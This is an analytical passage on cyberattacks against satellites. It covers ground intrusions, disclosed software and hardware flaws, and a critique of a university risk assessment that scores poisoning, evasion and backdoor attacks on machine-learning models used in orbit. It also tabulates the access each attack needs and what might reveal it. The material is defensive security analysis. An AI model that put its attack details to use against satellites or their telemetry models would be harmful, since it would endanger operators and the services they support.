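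Counts of cyber operations include many that don't reach a spacecraft. Vedomosti's *Космические пираты уже за углом* (2026) ("Space pirates are just around the corner"), a Russian opinion column, cites 237 cyber operations in the confrontation between Israel and Iran from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 71% were denial-of-service attacks on websites and online services, and such attacks don't change telemetry.

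Percentages can be even less informative. *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (Bernstein, 2026) reports a sharp rise after US and Israeli military operations in Iran. A 400% rise could mean an increase from 10 attacks to 50 or from 1,000 to 5,000. Security companies also publish figures like these, and they may have a commercial interest in making the threat look large.

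### From the ground network to the spacecraft

The best-known intrusion into a satellite operator's systems, the 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network, didn't reach the satellite itself. According to Peled and colleagues, the attackers entered the network's management systems through a misconfigured remote-access appliance. They then used malware to overwrite the memory of about 40,000 customer modems. Around 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe lost remote monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground*.

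Public reports rarely give enough detail to identify which part of a spacecraft an attack affected. Peled and colleagues add that such reports rarely confirm that an attacker moved from one onboard system to another. In March 2026, Vanlyssel and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case in which an onboard component had generated false telemetry. A later, non-exhaustive news search also found none.

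Researchers keep finding weaknesses that could give attackers access. In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Cycode disclosed a flaw in AIT-GUI, open-source NASA software for controlling spacecraft and instruments. 24tv.ua's *У космічних апаратів NASA знайшли критичну вразливість* ("Critical vulnerability found in NASA spacecraft") reports that the software's web server accepted connections from any network and required no password. An attacker could have sent commands to a spacecraft just by luring an operator to a malicious web page. The developers have fixed the flaw.

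CYSAT, which runs conferences on space security, lists two flaws in satellite hardware that have been disclosed but not reported as used in attacks. One is in a radio, and CYSAT says it puts 28 missions at risk. The other is in a reaction wheel whose firmware check was not a true cryptographic signature. An attacker who could install altered firmware on such a wheel might make it report false speeds to the attitude controller.

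The lack of confirmed onboard cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. Infosecurity Magazine notes that operators often record incidents as anomalies, contractors handle some discreetly, and governments classify others. In the rogue star tracker experiment, the program that produced the false readings couldn't be identified from the ground logs. If only one in 20 onboard attacks became public, ten attacks would have about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of leaving no public trace. The lack of confirmed cases makes frequent, obvious tampering unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against rare, well-hidden attacks.

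### Learned models in orbit

Peled and colleagues know of no publicly confirmed satellite incident caused by an attack on a machine-learning model. In Space.com's *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, Poirier says there has been no known AI-enabled cyberattack on space systems, though a Russian hacking group has used language models to research satellite communications. She is referring to attackers' use of AI, so her statement isn't evidence of whether anyone has attacked a model on a spacecraft.

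So few learned models have flown that an absence of attacks is unsurprising. If a group of satellites has operated for a combined $n$ years without an incident, the rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}\ \text{incidents per satellite per year}$$

at 95% confidence. Suppose ten satellites had each run a telemetry model for a year. Zero incidents would be compatible with up to 0.3 a year for each satellite, or one roughly every three years. Even this limit assumes that operators would recognise every attack. The models flown so far were also mostly experiments, which gave attackers little reason to bother with them. That could change if operators begin to rely on such models.

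### The Ben-Gurion risk assessment

No attacks on these models are on record, so estimates of the risk have to rely on judgement. Shigol and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University published the most detailed assessment in February 2026, adapting FRAME, their general method for scoring attacks on machine-learning systems. A language model guides the system's owner through a questionnaire about how the system is built and used. FRAME then ranks the threats using the answers, expert judgements about feasibility and impact, and success rates from published attacks.

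For satellites, Shigol and colleagues added weights for how easily an attacker could reach the model:

| Factor | Weights, from easiest to hardest to attack |
|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User equipment 1.0, ground systems 0.7, payload 0.4, spacecraft bus 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
| Owner | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

"Spacecraft bus" here means the satellite's core platform, including its power and attitude control, not the wiring or software that carries messages.

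They applied the method to five uses of machine learning, each based on a published study:

- a radio in low orbit that learns to avoid jamming
- a system that shapes the radio beams of a geostationary satellite
- a system that allocates frequencies between beams
- a ground detector of interference in satellite traffic
- a detector of faults in satellite telemetry

One poisoning attack was among the five highest-scoring threats in four of these cases, with an average score of 8.42. One evasion attack, which alters a model's inputs to cause a wrong answer, was in the top five in two of the cases and averaged 7.99.

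Those averages don't show that poisoning is the greater danger, because they cover different sets of cases, and scores vary more between cases than between the two attacks. Poisoning attacks, for example, average 7.34 for the anti-jamming radio and 9.35 for the beam-shaping system, a gap of about two points. The overall averages for the two attacks differ by only 0.43.

Both attacks are also "interactive decision-based", meaning that the attacker submits inputs and observes the model's decisions. This is easy with a public online service, but with a fault detector on a satellite, the attacker would need a way to insert readings and a way to see the alarms, and a failed attempt might alert the operators.

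Shigol and colleagues call their weights heuristic and tested whether changing them would alter the results. The two scenarios they describe change the gap between the weights for different orbits, for example by lowering the geostationary weight to 0.4. Attacks on the integrity of a model, such as poisoning, still ranked highest. But if the orbit weight multiplies the score of every attack on a satellite by the same factor, changing it can't alter their order. A more demanding test would vary the success rates of individual attacks. Neither test could measure how often real attackers try or succeed.

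The heatmap results conflict with the abstract, which singles out anti-jamming control and telemetry-based fault detection as especially vulnerable. Average scores for those two cases range from 6.26 to 7.23 across the security goals, compared with 8.34 to 9.03 for the other three cases. The low weight given to the spacecraft bus may explain the gap.

A separate table rates the relevance of each threat to each use of machine learning. For telemetry analysis, all five communication attacks (jamming, spoofing, man-in-the-middle attacks, denial of service and replay) appear to get the lowest rating, as do altered model inputs, backdoors and sensor spoofing. The symbol for high relevance disappears when software extracts text from the PDF, so this reading depends on counting the gaps as entries. Counted that way, every row has the right number of entries. The ratings are hard to reconcile with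 the paper's statement that jamming and spoofing can make anomaly detectors fail.

The frequency-allocation case has a smaller inconsistency. The text describes a model on the satellite's payload, but the heatmap labels it ground-based. Under the published weights, that would raise its access weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

The weights also measure how easy a system is to attack, which is only part of how likely an attack is. For example, the satellite a hostile state most wants to disrupt may be a well-protected government one. Shigol and colleagues recommend calibrating the weights with expert surveys and testing defences on real hardware. Until someone does this, the assessment is more useful for deciding what to ask about a mission than for ranking its threats.

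### What access each attack needs

User equipment gets the highest access weight because its interfaces are exposed. Some of it is also sold to the public. In March 2026, the security team Darknavy bought a Starlink terminal in Singapore and later gained full control of it, according to Mediasat's *Исследователи заявили о полном взломе терминала Starlink Standard Actuated* (2026) ("Researchers report full hack of the Starlink Standard Actuated terminal"). The team had to attack the hardware because software methods alone couldn't defeat the terminal's protections. Controlling a terminal doesn't give an attacker control of the satellite's telemetry.

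The low weight of 0.1 for the spacecraft bus makes sense if the attacker is an outsider, but not if the attacker is a malicious supplier, whose component is already inside the satellite at launch. The builder usually can't inspect that component's code, as *SpyChain* (2025), another study that used NASA's simulator, also notes.

Infosecurity Magazine cites a scenario from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which someone plugs a USB drive into a satellite during assembly or transport. It also reports that a study for the UK Space Agency rated supply-chain compromise among the most likely cyber threats to British space capabilities. These are expert judgements, but the public record contains no confirmed case of a component falsifying telemetry in orbit.

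| Attack | Access and knowledge needed | Best public evidence | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam a satellite's GNSS receiver | A transmitter within range | Interference measured in orbit | Repeated loss of signal over the same region |
| Broadcast false GNSS signals | A transmitter and public signal formats | Signals recorded in orbit, but no confirmed false position on a satellite | A sudden jump in position or an impossible clock drift |
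| Shift one satellite's position gradually | A transmitter, precise signal control and an accurate orbit prediction | No confirmed case on a satellite | Growing disagreement with the predicted orbit |
| Alter the training archive | Access to ground computers | Ground intrusions, but no confirmed poisoning of a telemetry model | Comparison with a protected copy |
| Forge readings on board | A malicious component or program, and knowledge of message formats | A simulator experiment | Other sensors or a log of bus messages |
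| Calculate small changes that fool a model | Control of its inputs, plus the model or data to build a substitute | Tests on recorded telemetry | Accurate independent sensors, compared over long periods |

The easiest attacks to mount use a distant transmitter, and they tend to be the easiest to notice. The transmitter affects every receiver within range, so the attacker can't use it to alter only one battery reading. Its signal must be strong enough to disturb the target, so other satellites can often measure it and help locate the source. The attacker also usually can't see how the target responds, which makes it hard to keep an error just below an alarm threshold.

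Running a malicious program on board requires the access that is hardest to get, but it gives the attacker the best chance of staying hidden. The program can change one value and leave the rest alone. If it can read the other messages on the software bus, it can also keep the false value consistent with them and watch for an alarm.

Ground systems can be an exception. The AIT-GUI flaw would have let an attacker send commands through an operator's own browser, without a transmitter or a contact at a supplier. Because those commands could have looked routine, the security researchers advised administrators to check their command histories as well as install the update.

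An obvious attack can also distract operators from a hidden one. If they expect GPS to fail over a region, they may blame jamming for gaps that a malicious program caused.

Conspicuous attacks are more likely to enter the public record. Peled and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may over-represent both attacks on signals and attacks on Western operators. A mission that divided its security budget in proportion to reported incidents would therefore spend too little on threats from inside the spacecraft. Operators can expect a satellite to lose GPS when it crosses a known jamming zone. But no one has a credible estimate of how likely a malicious component is, so a mission has to decide whether to authenticate the software bus by weighing the damage a forged reading could do against what the protection costs.
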